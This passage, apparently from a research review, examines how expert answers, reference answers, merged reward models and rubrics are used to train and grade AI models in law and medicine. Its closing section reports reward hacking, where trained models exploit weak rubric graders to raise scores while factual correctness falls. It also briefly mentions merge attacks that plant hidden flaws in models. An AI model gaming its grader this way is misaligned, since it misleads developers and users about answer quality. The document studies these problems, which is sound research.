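1. The model answers a batch of questions that experts have already answered.
2. An update to the reward raises the scores of the experts' answers and lowers the scores of the model's.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model to earn more of the new reward, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.
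4. The model writes fresh answers and the cycle repeats.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) shows that with this penalty the procedure has the same objective as imitation, to make the experts' answers as probable as possible. Unlike in imitation, the model practises on its own answers and can reason before giving them. But if the experts are split, the ideal result is still a model that picks between their answers at random, in the same proportions as the experts.

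The reward can also end up measuring style instead of reasoning. If the lawyers number their paragraphs and the model doesn't, numbering alone distinguishes their answers, and the model can raise its score by adding numbers. To counter this, Fanconi and colleagues add the model's own reasoning to the good examples whenever it reaches the expert's final answer, and add corrupted copies of the expert's reasoning to the bad ones. This discourages judging by style, but it makes the expert's conclusion the test of good reasoning, so a careful argument for a different conclusion is labeled bad even if other experts would accept it.

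Cai and colleagues use a critic, a model that compares an expert's answer with the trained model's answer and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. In principle, a tie could cover two acceptable legal opinions. But in their mathematics runs, the critic's reward for a tie was a little over half its reward for a correct identification, so declaring a tie increased its expected reward only when it was close to guessing. A critic that recognised the expert's habits would get more reward by picking the expert's answer, however sound the other answer was.

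### What the experiments found

The closest test in a specialist field is medical. Fanconi and colleagues trained three small open models on MedReason, a set of clinical reasoning problems, and compared the learned reward with imitation of the same demonstrations. They tried scoring the reasoning once at the end, every 15 tokens, or at every token. The best version for each model scored higher than imitation on Qwen2.5-7B (67.1% against 65.4%) and Qwen3-4B (69.2% against 67.4%), but lower on Llama 3.1 8B (77.6% against 79.5%). The two methods were about equal on medicine, because the margins of error were at least 2 points either way and picking the best of three versions after seeing the results favours the learned reward. The gain was much larger on school arithmetic, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 85.8% with the learned reward and 70.1% with imitation.

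The learned reward also provided a score for choosing among answers, which imitation alone does not. The trained models wrote 16 answers to each medical problem, and using the reward to choose one was more accurate than choosing at random in all nine combinations of model and reward, by 0.1 to 5.8 points.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, built a reward that a person can inspect. It uses eight features of an answer, including its length, its mix of topics, and an AI grader's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained one model to answer for adults or for children, with a separate reward for each audience. With 500 demonstrations, imitation alone beat the original model in 57.9% of decided comparisons, as judged by an AI grader, and adding the learned reward raised this to 65.5%. With 4,000 demonstrations, the figures were 79.0%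 and 85.8%.

The separate rewards are most relevant to disagreement between experts. A developer could fit one reward to the answers of the safety-first psychiatrist and another to those of the psychiatrist who cared most about engagement, then compare the two rewards' weights on the eight features. This would work only if the features captured what the psychiatrists disagreed about, and length and topic probably wouldn't. The developer would also have to know in advance which school each expert belonged to.

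Language models, not practising specialists, wrote the demonstrations in both experiments. Doctors checked the quality of the MedReason answers, and GPT-5.1 wrote the answers for adults and children. Cai and colleagues tested their method on mathematics and poetry. There appears to be no comparable experiment in law or security, so the case for learning a reward from lawyers' or analysts' own answers rests on results from other fields.

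### Showing the answer to a grader

The simplest way to use an expert's answer is to show it to an AI grader. *Unilaw-R1* (2025) trains a legal model partly on an AI grader's judgment of whether its output fits a standard legal answer. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (2025) rewards a medical model for reasoning that resembles expert examples.

Reference answers can save much expert time. For *Beyond Case Law*, a 2026 test of questions about statutes, two of the researchers checked GPT-4o's answers against official ones. The paper reports that this didn't require specialised legal expertise, and the two raters reached a kappa of 0.88. The AI grader was stricter than the people. It failed 15% of the answers they considered correct, or 10.8% of all answers, and passed only 0.9% of all answers against their judgment. It rejected some accurate answers because they were less specific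 than the official ones. Using this grader as a reward would push a model towards the level of detail in the official answers, whether or not a client needed it.

In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the term "solution fixation bias" for the more general problem of graders marking down valid answers because they differ from the reference. They also found that references help on average. On a general set of answer pairs, a reference raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 69.2% to 74.0%.

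Graders without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes this error and the low scores that graders with a reference give to valid answers missing from it. The paper adds that averaging several AI graders doesn't correct those low scores, because the graders all give them.

### How LegalRewardBench was built

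*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on reference answers in law. Its benchmark contains 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, and a grader's accuracy is the share of pairs on which it picks the answer with the better label. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for a different benchmark, which is based on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and labelled entirely by AI graders.

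Huang and colleagues sort the tasks into five levels. Knowledge tasks include reciting a statute, and understanding tasks include extracting a timeline from a case file. Analysis tasks cover evidence and disputed issues, decision tasks cover predicting sentences and judgments, and writing tasks cover drafting indictments and defence pleadings.

Every task came with a reference answer. About 30 language models wrote candidate answers, and annotators with legal training wrote a rubric for each task, based partly on the reference. Simple rules scored the candidates on statute recitation and sentence prediction, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the rest against the rubrics. In each pair, the better answer had to rank in the top half of the candidates and outscore the worse one by at least 10%. One of five master's students in law then checked each pair, which entered the benchmark only if the student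 preferred the higher-scoring answer. The students spent 560 hours checking pairs, or about 25 minutes for each pair kept.

In a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs, about 67, human agreement was 79.2%, or 83.9% excluding ties. It ranged by level from 64.7% on analysis to 96.2% on writing, though these figures are rough with so few pairs. The high agreement on writing is surprising because drafting seems to leave more room for taste than analysing evidence. On writing tasks, annotators could read Gemini's explanation of its scores, which may have drawn them towards the same verdict.

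### What a reference answer adds

Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate grader tested, picked the preferred answer 86.85% of the time without a reference and 91.81% with one. The much smaller Qwen3-14B improved from 77.84% to 86.14% when given a reference, almost matching Claude's accuracy without one. The table shows the change in percentage points at each level.

| Level | Pairs | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-14B | GPT-4o | Kimi-K2.5 |
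|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 306 | +3.1 | +6.4 | +14.1 | +10.6 | +1.1 |
| Understanding | 228 | +8.8 | +9.0 | +12.1 | +6.4 | +2.6 |
| Analysis | 377 | +2.0 | +4.5 | +2.8 | +0.8 | +1.9 |
| Decision | 296 | +8.6 | +15.0 | +8.8 | +5.6 | +9.1 |
| Writing | 124 | +2.8 | +6.1 | +2.8 | −3.2 | −5.2 |

Some of these gains follow from how the labels were made. The annotators could see the reference answer when they wrote the rubrics, and the rubrics guided the scores. A grader given the reference therefore has some of the information behind those scores, so its accuracy would rise even if the reference were only one of several good answers.

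Sentence prediction is the clearest case of a reference answer making grading easier. In one item, a man in Xinyi ran a clinic from his home without a licence and carried on after three administrative penalties. The reference sentence is 16 months. The scoring rule starts at 100 and deducts a point for each month of difference, so a prediction of 18 months scores 98 and one of 30 months scores 86. The grader only has to subtract, rather than judge which sentence suits the offence better. Tasks of this kind supply 137 of the 296 decision pairs, which probably explains much of GPT-5.2's 15-point gain at that level.

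On writing tasks, giving the graders the reference lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 68.55% to 65.32% and Kimi-K2.5's from 71.77% to 66.53%. These drops amount to about four and six of the 124 pairs, so they may be due to chance. If they are real, one explanation is solution fixation, because two good defence pleadings can lead with different arguments and a grader may penalise the one that departs from the reference. Another is length, because the writing tasks are already more than four times as long as the average task and a reference gives the grader more to read. Replacing the reference with an equally good pleading built on a different argument would help to separate the two explanations. If the graders' preferences followed the new reference, fixation would be the better explanation.

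### Why legal training helped less than expected

Reference answers exist only for questions that experts have already answered. For new questions, a developer needs a grader that can judge answers without a reference, and the obvious way to build one is to train it on legal material.

Huang and colleagues built a training set of about 39,000 pairs, mostly from judicial exam data. For each question, GPT-5.2 compared six answers with the reference, and the best and worst became a pair. They used these pairs to train two kinds of reward model, one that outputs a single score and one that writes out a judgment:

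| Grader | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no reference | 75.69% | 65.78% |
| Untrained, shown the reference | 82.26% | 71.11% |
| Trained to output a score | 72.95% | 72.58% |
| Trained to write a judgment | 78.96% | 70.81% |

Training Qwen3-8B to output a score made it worse, while training it to write judgments added about 3 points, half of what it gained from just seeing the reference. Huang and colleagues conclude that legal reward models bring limited and inconsistent gains. This fits Qwen3-8B better than the weaker Qwen2.5-7B, which gained 5 to 7 points from the same data and did about as well after training as it had with the reference. A weak model may have had more to learn from GPT-5.2's labels than a fairly good one. No lawyers compared the training pairs, so the result is little evidence of what 39,000 labels from lawyers would achieve.

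LegalOne-8B, a model that specialises in law, scored 74.68% overall at judging legal answers, slightly below the general-purpose Qwen3-8B. It scored higher than Qwen3-8B on knowledge (83.50% against 76.47%) but lower on writing (54.84% against 70.56%), where it was close to guessing. This is one model, so the result shows only that legal knowledge doesn't guarantee that a model will judge legal answers well.

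General models also beat the existing reward models overall, though size explains part of the difference. The best existing reward model scored about 78% with 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights), probably far fewer than the leading general models have. It scored higher than the untrained Qwen3-8B, which is the same size.

The benchmark predicts which graders are useful for choosing answers. Huang and colleagues had ten graders each pick the best of a small model's four answers to questions from two other Chinese legal tests. Ranking the graders by the resulting scores gave almost the same order as the benchmark (a rank correlation of 0.98). The best grader raised the small model's score from 51.0 to 54.3. But choosing among four answers gives little opportunity to exploit a grader's errors, so this experiment doesn't show whether the same graders would remain reliable under over-optimisation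 in training.

### How the benchmark handles disagreement

A rule first removed pairs with close scores, and the benchmark then kept only those on which a student agreed with the automatic label. This makes sense for a test that needs one right choice per pair. But the 91.81% accuracy was therefore measured on cases selected for agreement, so it is little evidence of how Claude would judge a question that divides lawyers.

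The filter doesn't reliably remove contested cases either. If lawyers were evenly split on each of 200 pairs, a single student checking each pair would agree with the automatic label about half the time, so about 100 pairs would stay in the benchmark. Nothing would distinguish them from pairs on which every lawyer would agree. If three or more students had checked each pair, split votes could have identified many of the contested ones.

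The double-blind check suggests that some remain. Excluding ties, human checkers agreed with the automatic labels 86.1% of the time. Claude with a reference agreed more often. It may read more carefully, particularly when documents are long. But where the label reflects one of several defensible preferences, Claude's higher agreement is not evidence that it has better legal judgment than a second person with legal training.

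### Where law has a determinate answer

Many legal questions have one right answer. In an item based on the judicial exam, a company fails to pay a fine of 70,000 yuan on time. The agency may add 3% of the fine per day, up to the amount of the original fine. This surcharge comes to 2,100 yuan a day and reaches the limit on the 34th day. The preferred answer gives the rate and the limit, while the rejected one mentions only a specified proportion. Lawyers would agree that the first answer is better, so a reference answer works well here. For rules this definite, *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes translating the law into a formal language so that a proof-checking program can supply the reward.

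The law only partly determines a sentence. China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) gives a range of 3 to 10 years for robbery without aggravating circumstances, and the judge chooses within that range. If a court imposed 48 months and the benchmark's scoring rule used that as the reference, a lawful prediction of 96 months would score 52. A prediction of 24 months would score higher, at 76, even though it would be unlawful unless another provision permitted a sentence below the minimum. A better reward would first check the legal limits and then compare the prediction with the spread of sentences in similar cases.

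Other questions depend on words such as "reasonable" or "serious", which clearly apply in some cases and are borderline in others. *Vagueness in Law* (2000) argues that this vagueness belongs to the law itself, not merely to its wording, and that it makes the law's application indeterminate in many cases. Franzone and colleagues note that legal answers can rarely be reached by deduction alone and often require weighing competing considerations.

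Agreement can be very low on questions of this kind. In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), annotators judging whether a simplified text kept the legal meaning of the original agreed only 26% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found that Thai bar examiners grading a single exam agreed where the grading rules prescribed a mark but disagreed where the rules gave no guidance.

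Legal philosophers disagree about what happens at that boundary. H. L. A. Hart held that when the rules don't settle a case, a judge has to make a choice. On that view, two lawyers who disagree about a borderline case may both be within the law. Ronald Dworkin replied that the principles behind the rules still bind judges, in which case one of the lawyers may be wrong. But even if Dworkin is right, nobody has an answer key that would show a developer which lawyer is wrong, and using one lawyer's answer as the reference doesn't establish that it is correct.

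A developer could collect a reference answer for each recognised position, but the reward would then depend on how the grader combines the scores. Suppose it scores each answer from 0 to 1 against two references. An answer that argues one position well might score 1 and 0, while a vague compromise scores 0.6 and 0.6. Averaging favours the compromise, 0.6 to 0.5. Taking the higher score favours the clear answer, 1 to 0.6, but an answer could then earn full marks even if it leaves the client unaware of the other position. To prevent this, the experts would have to include the disagreement and the reasons for it in each reference. An expert writing alone may not realise that a colleague would answer differently, so at least two experts would need to answer each question independently before the developer decides which questions need more than one reference.

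## Merging a specialist model into a general reward model

Huang and colleagues used about 39,000 labelled pairs to train a legal reward model, and the gains were uneven. Model merging is meant to add specialist knowledge without any new training. Models trained on specialist text are much easier to find than specialist preference labels, and many are free to download. In 2024, Lin and colleagues proposed merging one of these models into a general reward model, a method they called DogeRM, for "domain knowledge merged reward model".

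### How the merge works

A language model has an embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, a stack of transformer layers, which does most of the processing, and an output layer, which predicts the next token. A reward model has a scoring layer in place of that output layer. Lin and colleagues take one model of each kind, both trained from the same base model, and average their transformer layers weight by weight:

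```
merged weight = λ · specialist's weight + (1 - λ) · reward model's weight
```

Here λ is the specialist's share, from 0 to 1 (not the penalty in the RLHF objective). The same formula applies to the embeddings of tokens that both models have, while a token found in only one model keeps that model's embedding. The merged model uses the reward model's scoring layer unchanged and omits the specialist's output layer.

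Imagine a reward model with only three weights, each giving its response to one feature of a medical answer, and a scoring layer that doubles their sum:

| Feature of the answer | Reward model | Specialist | Merged, λ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear writing | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| Correct dose | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.83 |
| List of warning signs | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.65 |

Answer A is clearly written but gives the wrong dose, while the clumsier Answer B gives the right one. The general reward model alone scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.4, so B has a 17% chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry formula. After the merge, A scores 1.44 and B scores 1.66, which raises B's chance to 55%. At λ = 0.2, A would still have scored higher. A drawback of the merge is that a list of warning signs now adds 1.3 points to an answer instead of 2.0.

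Real models have billions of weights, and no single one stands for a correct dose. Averaging two models can work only if the same weights serve roughly the same purposes in both, so the models need a common base. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that a network's internal units can be reordered without changing what it computes. Two networks trained from scratch will have their units in unrelated orders, so averaging them mixes unrelated features. Starting from one base mostly prevents this because both networks largely keep its order, but merging can still fail. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which merging CodeLlama with Llama-2-Chat badly hurt performance, although both descend from Llama 2.

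### What DogeRM gained

Lin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on general preference labels written by GPT-4. They merged it in turn with two mathematics models, MetaMath and MAmmoTH, and with a programming model they had trained themselves. RewardBench, their main test, consists of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, so guessing scores 50%. They also had each reward model choose the best of 16 answers to school arithmetic problems from a set called GSM8K. All the merges in this table used λ = 0.35, and the figures are percentages:

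| Test | Reward model alone | With MetaMath | With MAmmoTH | With code model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, mathematics | 68.2 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 71.8 |
| RewardBench, harder chat | 47.6 | 44.5 | 44.7 | 45.6 |
| RewardBench, safety | 44.6 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 43.9 |
| GSM8K, best of 16 | 35.3 | 40.7 | 40.5 | – |

The gains in mathematics are large. One corrected error involved two versions of a program that counts the bucketfuls needed to empty several wells. Only the merged model preferred the correct version, which rounds each well's count up, to the one that rounds it down.

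The RewardBench figure probably overstates the method's benefit. In its mathematics pairs, the better answer is a reference solution and the worse one is a mistaken solution by GPT-4, so a reward model can gain points by telling the two styles apart. A second reward model, based on Mistral, rose from 55.0% to 85.0% on these pairs after a merge, but its best-of-16 result rose only from 44.2% to 46.6%. Best-of-16 is the fairer test because the same model wrote all 16 answers. On that test, the first reward model gained about 5 points, which is still a good gain given that merging required no training.

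It is also unclear how much of the gain came from specialist knowledge. Both mathematics models raised accuracy on RewardBench's programming pairs by at least 5 points, about as much as the programming model did. Merging may have added a general skill at following careful reasoning, which would also be useful in law or medicine but isn't knowledge of either field.

Merging slightly reduced accuracy on harder chat and safety, where the reward model was already less accurate than chance. A hospital that merged medical knowledge into such a model would still have a reward model that judges responses to dangerous requests poorly. In the Mistral merge, safety accuracy also fell, but accuracy on harder chat improved.

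Lin and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. Accuracy fell when λ was large, and they recommend 0.2 to 0.5. Choosing λ requires labelled pairs. Using such pairs to train the reward model directly did no more good in their test, where a small set of mathematics pairs raised its RewardBench mathematics score only from 68.2% to 68.7%. If that holds elsewhere, a developer with about a hundred labels from cardiologists should use them to choose λ.

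GPT-4, rather than human experts, labelled both the data used to train the reward model and the data used to choose λ. Lin and colleagues tested only models with 7 billion parameters, and did not test medicine or law. They also did not train a model against the merged reward, so their results provide no evidence about over-optimisation.

### Knowledge and judgment

A mathematics model learns to write solutions, so merging it into a reward model adds information about what correct mathematics looks like. The link between correct answers and high scores has to come from the reward model. The specialist's training does not require a large internal value to mean "good". If its weight for a correct dose in the example had been −2.0, its output layer could still have learned to use that value to write correct doses. But the merge discards that layer. The merged weight would be −0.57, and the reward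 model would penalise correct doses. Such reversals are less likely, but still possible, when the two models share a base model.

This method also suits mathematics because the better solution is nearly always the correct one. In medicine, two answers can both be correct but differ in whether they mention a rare risk or send the patient to a clinic. The psychiatrists disagreed about disclaimers despite their knowledge of psychiatry, and a model trained on every psychiatry textbook would still need a rule for how much weight to give a disclaimer.

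Even where answers are simply right or wrong, models often fail to use what they know when judging. In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models solve problems and, separately, judge pairs of answers to the same problems. Models that solved more problems were better judges on average, but the models still misjudged 14% to 37% of the pairs for problems they had solved. On one set of hard science questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 44.5% wrong, close to guessing. When shown the correct answers, the models judged about 95% of pairs correctly, so most of the errors came from failing to solve the problem again while judging. Training Qwen2.5-7B to write its own solution before giving a verdict raised its average judging accuracy from 67.0% to 72.7%. A merged reward model like Lin and colleagues' can't do this because it outputs a score without writing anything first.

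For *Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), three general practitioners compared pairs of answers to 1,026 questions about medical images. Models built for medicine, such as HuatuoGPT-Vision, hardly beat chance at predicting the doctors' choices. Many general models of similar size scored only 52% to 57%, so medical training hadn't obviously made the specialists worse at judging, but it hadn't made them good at it. Training on examples of judging helped substantially. These results are consistent with the earlier finding that the law-specialised model judged legal answers slightly worse than a general one.

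None of these specialist models had been merged, and a reward model's scoring layer might use knowledge that the specialists fail to apply when asked for a verdict. The mathematics results suggest that this can happen, but it still needs to be tested in other fields.

### Later tests of merging

The same group soon tried the reverse, adding judgment to a model that already had the knowledge. In *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) merged a text-only reward model into a model that can read images. On VL-RewardBench, a set of 1,250 answer pairs about images, the text reward model scored 38.9% and the image model 42.9%, both worse than guessing. Merging the two by plain averaging raised the score to 51.0%, which is indistinguishable from chance on a test of this size.

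A more elaborate merge reached 59.7% accuracy. Without the images, accuracy fell to 44.5%, so the merged model was using them. The method takes each model's task vector, the list of changes that training made to the base model's weights, and randomly drops a share of the changes. It then enlarges the rest to compensate and adds both vectors to the base. Li and colleagues needed 400 labelled pairs to choose the settings, and the best settings varied from test to test. They did no reinforcement learning either.

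*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reports less encouraging results for reward models that score how well a generated picture matches a request. HPSv3, which was trained on more than a million preference pairs, scored 66.9% on a test of matching captions to pictures, while the model it was built from scored 83.4%. Preference training had taught it what people prefer but reduced its visual accuracy. Su and colleagues trained a smaller reward model and averaged it with its own base model to try to recover the lost accuracy. The merged model's visual accuracy was lower than a straight line between the two models' scores would predict, and accuracy on human preferences was highest without merging.

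Su and colleagues point out that the theory behind merging covers only the task a model was trained on, not its other skills. The same limit applies to DogeRM, which merged two models trained on different tasks. Su and colleagues tested a model of 2 billion parameters, and He and colleagues found that small models merge worse. In He and colleagues' tests of five fields, when the base models had only learned to predict text, the best merges kept up to about 80% of the specialists' performance at 2 to 3 billion parameters and more than 90% at 8 to 9 billion. When the base models had also learned to follow instructions, merges consistently kept more than 90%. Size may therefore explain part of the failure, although small models don't always merge badly.

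Better training pairs worked where merging hadn't. Su and colleagues turned existing questions about images into pairs with one picture and two captions, only one of them accurate. Because the picture was the same, the reward model couldn't choose by the picture's appearance. Adding these pairs to the training data improved both visual accuracy and preference accuracy. A medical equivalent might pair one dosing answer with two patients, an adult for whom it is right and a child for whom it is dangerous. A pharmacist could check such pairs quickly, because the correct choice depends on a fact.

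A hospital or law firm would probably want several specialties in one reward model. Lin and colleagues merged mathematics and programming models, each with a weight of 0.2, and kept most of the gains in both subjects. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) reports weaker results from merging four specialists in a model that makes decisions rather than writing text. Averaging them kept about 52% of their gains. Adding all four task vectors at full strength kept about 42% and lowered general accuracy by 9 points.

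Song and Zheng's March 2026 survey found no published studies of model merging in cybersecurity or law, and its medical examples are models that answer questions rather than score answers. There appears to have been no test of a merged reward model in any of the three fields since then. The survey also describes attacks in which someone publishes a model built to plant a hidden flaw in any model it is merged with, which gives security teams a further reason for caution. A flaw planted in a reward model could affect every model trained with that reward model.

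### One score and no dissenters

Suppose a developer trains a separate reward model on each of three psychiatrists' labels and uses all three to compare two replies. On one question, the gaps between the replies' scores are +1.5, +1.5 and −3.0. On another, all three gaps are 0. The average is 0 both times, even though the psychiatrists disagree sharply on the first question and agree on the second. Merging the three models into one would leave roughly that average, and nobody could tell from it which psychiatrist objected.

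Keeping reward models separate preserves the disagreement between them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trains against either the lowest of several scores or their average minus a penalty that grows with their variance. Both rules discourage answers that some of the models score badly. Song and Zheng report that averaging the weights of several reward models makes the result harder to exploit in training, which is an argument for merging. But a developer who wants to send cases where the models disagree to a doctor needs the separate scores.

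Separate scores can still mislead, because reward models can differ for reasons other than expert disagreement. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) describes ten reward models that were trained under identical conditions but gave different scores, and on some pairs they disagreed about which answer was better. To capture dissent, each model has to learn from a different expert or school. That requires many labels from each, an expense that merging was meant to avoid.

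DogeRM draws on general preferences and specialist text. Neither records two experts judging the same answer, so the merge has no expert disagreement to preserve. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that a reward model that outputs one number has no principled way to express uncertainty. Merging can even produce a false sign of uncertainty. In Lin and colleagues' programming tests, the score gap between good and bad answers shrank steadily as λ rose. A smaller gap means a win probability nearer 50%, which could be mistaken for disagreement among experts even though only the model's weights had changed.

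The field's experts contribute to the method only by labelling the pairs used to choose λ. If a safety-first psychiatrist's labels favour λ = 0.2 and a colleague's favour 0.4, the developer has to choose one of these values or compromise on 0.3.

Looking for dissent would take fewer resources if the same reward model were merged separately with specialists trained on different schools' writings, such as the case law of two jurisdictions, and the answers on which the results differ were flagged. This would need a control, because models can disagree even when there is no difference in standards between them. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained two small scoring models on separate halves of the same data. The two tied on a standard benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations. Merging with specialists trained on random halves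 of one jurisdiction's cases would show how much disagreement arises by accident, and a lawyer would need to review only disagreement beyond that level.

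## Training a medical model on rubrics scored by an AI

A rubric puts the scoring standard in writing, where a doctor can read it and object, whereas a merged reward model outputs only a number. OpenAI built HealthBench's rubrics to test finished models, while *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics as the reward signal during training. The paper appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

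### From a reference answer to a score

Gunjal and colleagues collected 20,166 medical questions from public datasets, about half of them on diagnosis. GPT-4o read each question and its reference answer, then wrote a rubric with an average of 7.5 criteria. It labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake to avoid).

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates that a full correction would take 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends starting with about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause harm. The table lists four of GPT-4o's seven criteria, shortened, with their weights for explicit scoring. The two answers are invented. Answer A recommends 150 mEq and adds nothing else,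 while Answer B recommends 400 mEq and gives a long explanation.

| Criterion | Category | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Explains why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first | Important | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Says that the test results indicate severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
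| Mentions the risks of correcting too fast | Pitfall | 0.9 | Not met | Met |

In explicit scoring, an AI grader (GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model) decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a formula adds up the weights:

```
r(x, y) = Σ w_j · c_j(x, y) / Σ w_j
```

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if answer y to question x meets it and 0 if not. Answer A scores 1.0/2.9, or 0.34. Answer B scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66, despite the wrong dose. On the full set of seven criteria, an answer that got only the dose wrong would score 0.81. GPT-4o's instructions describe an essential criterion as one that an answer must meet to be valid, but with a weighted sum, an answer can fail an essential criterion and still score highly.

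In implicit scoring, the grader sees the answer and the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10, which is rescaled to between 0 and 1. The grader could treat the wrong dose as disqualifying and rate A at 6 and B at 3. But the rating doesn't show how the grader weighed the criteria, so a doctor who disagrees with it has no weight to change.

### From a score to an update

The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B, writes 16 answers to each question, and the grader scores them all. An algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

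```
advantage = (score - group average) / group standard deviation
```

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If eight of the 16 answers resembled A and eight resembled B, each answer like B would have an advantage of +1 and each answer like A an advantage of −1, so the model would become more likely to give the wrong dose.

When a model's answers are otherwise alike, dividing by the standard deviation can give a minor criterion as much influence on training as a vital one, which matters for contested criteria. If 15 answers tie and one scores higher because it meets one more criterion, its advantage is about 3.9, whether that criterion is the essential dose or the optional remark about test results.

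Splitting a judgment into criteria reduces random grading errors. According to a formula in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026), if errors on the four criteria above were independent, the total score would have less than a third of the error variance of a single verdict. Systematic errors would remain, and a model can learn to exploit them during training.

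### What training on rubrics gained

Gunjal and colleagues report relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench over direct scoring, in which the grader rates answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. A 31% gain would raise a score of 20 to about 26. Implicit scoring did best overall, with a small but consistent lead over scoring against a reference answer. Four generic criteria used for every question did worse than rubrics written for each question.

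A separate experiment compared sources of rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, for which doctors' rubrics already existed, and tested on 1,000 others. All the rubric rows use implicit scoring:

| Training method | Score on 1,000 HealthBench conversations |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Direct scoring | 23.9% |
| Scoring against a reference answer | 31.7% |
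| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Doctors' rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The weakest rubric method beat scoring against a reference answer by 0.3 points, a gap too small to be sure of on 1,000 conversations, though Gunjal and colleagues call the improvement significant. The evidence is clearer that a rubric and a reference answer work better together than either does alone. Rubrics that an AI wrote from reference answers did about as well as rubrics written by doctors.

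In another test, labelling criteria by importance made little difference. Rubrics without the labels scored 38.8%, against 37.2% with them. An average score may not reveal any benefit, though, since the labels are meant to make a dangerous dose count for more than a small omission.

GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and testing, so a model that had learned to tailor its answers to this particular grader would also score higher on the test.

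### Where doctors come in

Medical judgment entered the main experiment through the reference answers, which Gunjal and colleagues call proxies for expert supervision because language models may have written some of them. No doctor wrote the training criteria, chose their weights or graded the training answers, but doctors had written the HealthBench rubrics used in the final test.

Later projects have automated more of the work. *RubricHub* (2026) combines criteria from several AI models into 110,000 rubrics. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with them scored 69.3 on HealthBench, higher than GPT-5. *ConRub-Med* (2026) builds medical rubrics from criteria on which several models agree, so that no single model's quirks determine the reward. This filter could also remove a sound criterion that only one model proposes, such as a standard that a minority of doctors hold.

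Clinicians keep a larger role in *CLR-voyance* (2026), which trains a model for hospital care. They revised the rubric for each case and then used it to grade answers. The AI grader matched their pooled verdicts with a kappa of 0.42. That is moderate agreement on the Landis and Koch scale the paper cites, though the paper calls it substantial.

### Higher scores for worse answers

The clearest evidence that models exploit rubrics comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained one medical model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they had three leading AI models check the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met. They counted the grader's verdict as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

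With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of new verdicts that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% over training. The model was increasingly learning things that only its grader would credit. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders mistakenly passed two-part criteria when the answer met only one part, credited claims that the answer only implied, and accepted related points in place of the required ones. In the acidosis example, a grader might accept "150 mEq" with no mention of the four hours.

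Even training with the better grader didn't ensure better answers. The three leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

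Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to how rubrics assign points. In the rubrics they used, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, and 8.6% went to checking whether it was correct or avoided a fault. In HealthBench's doctor-written rubrics, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. A rubric's author can list the facts an answer should contain but can't list every way it might mislead, so a model can gain points by adding material.

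This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational, and no doctor made the comparison without a rubric. AI graders may also penalize long answers more than patients would. The fall in factual correctness is harder to attribute to preference.

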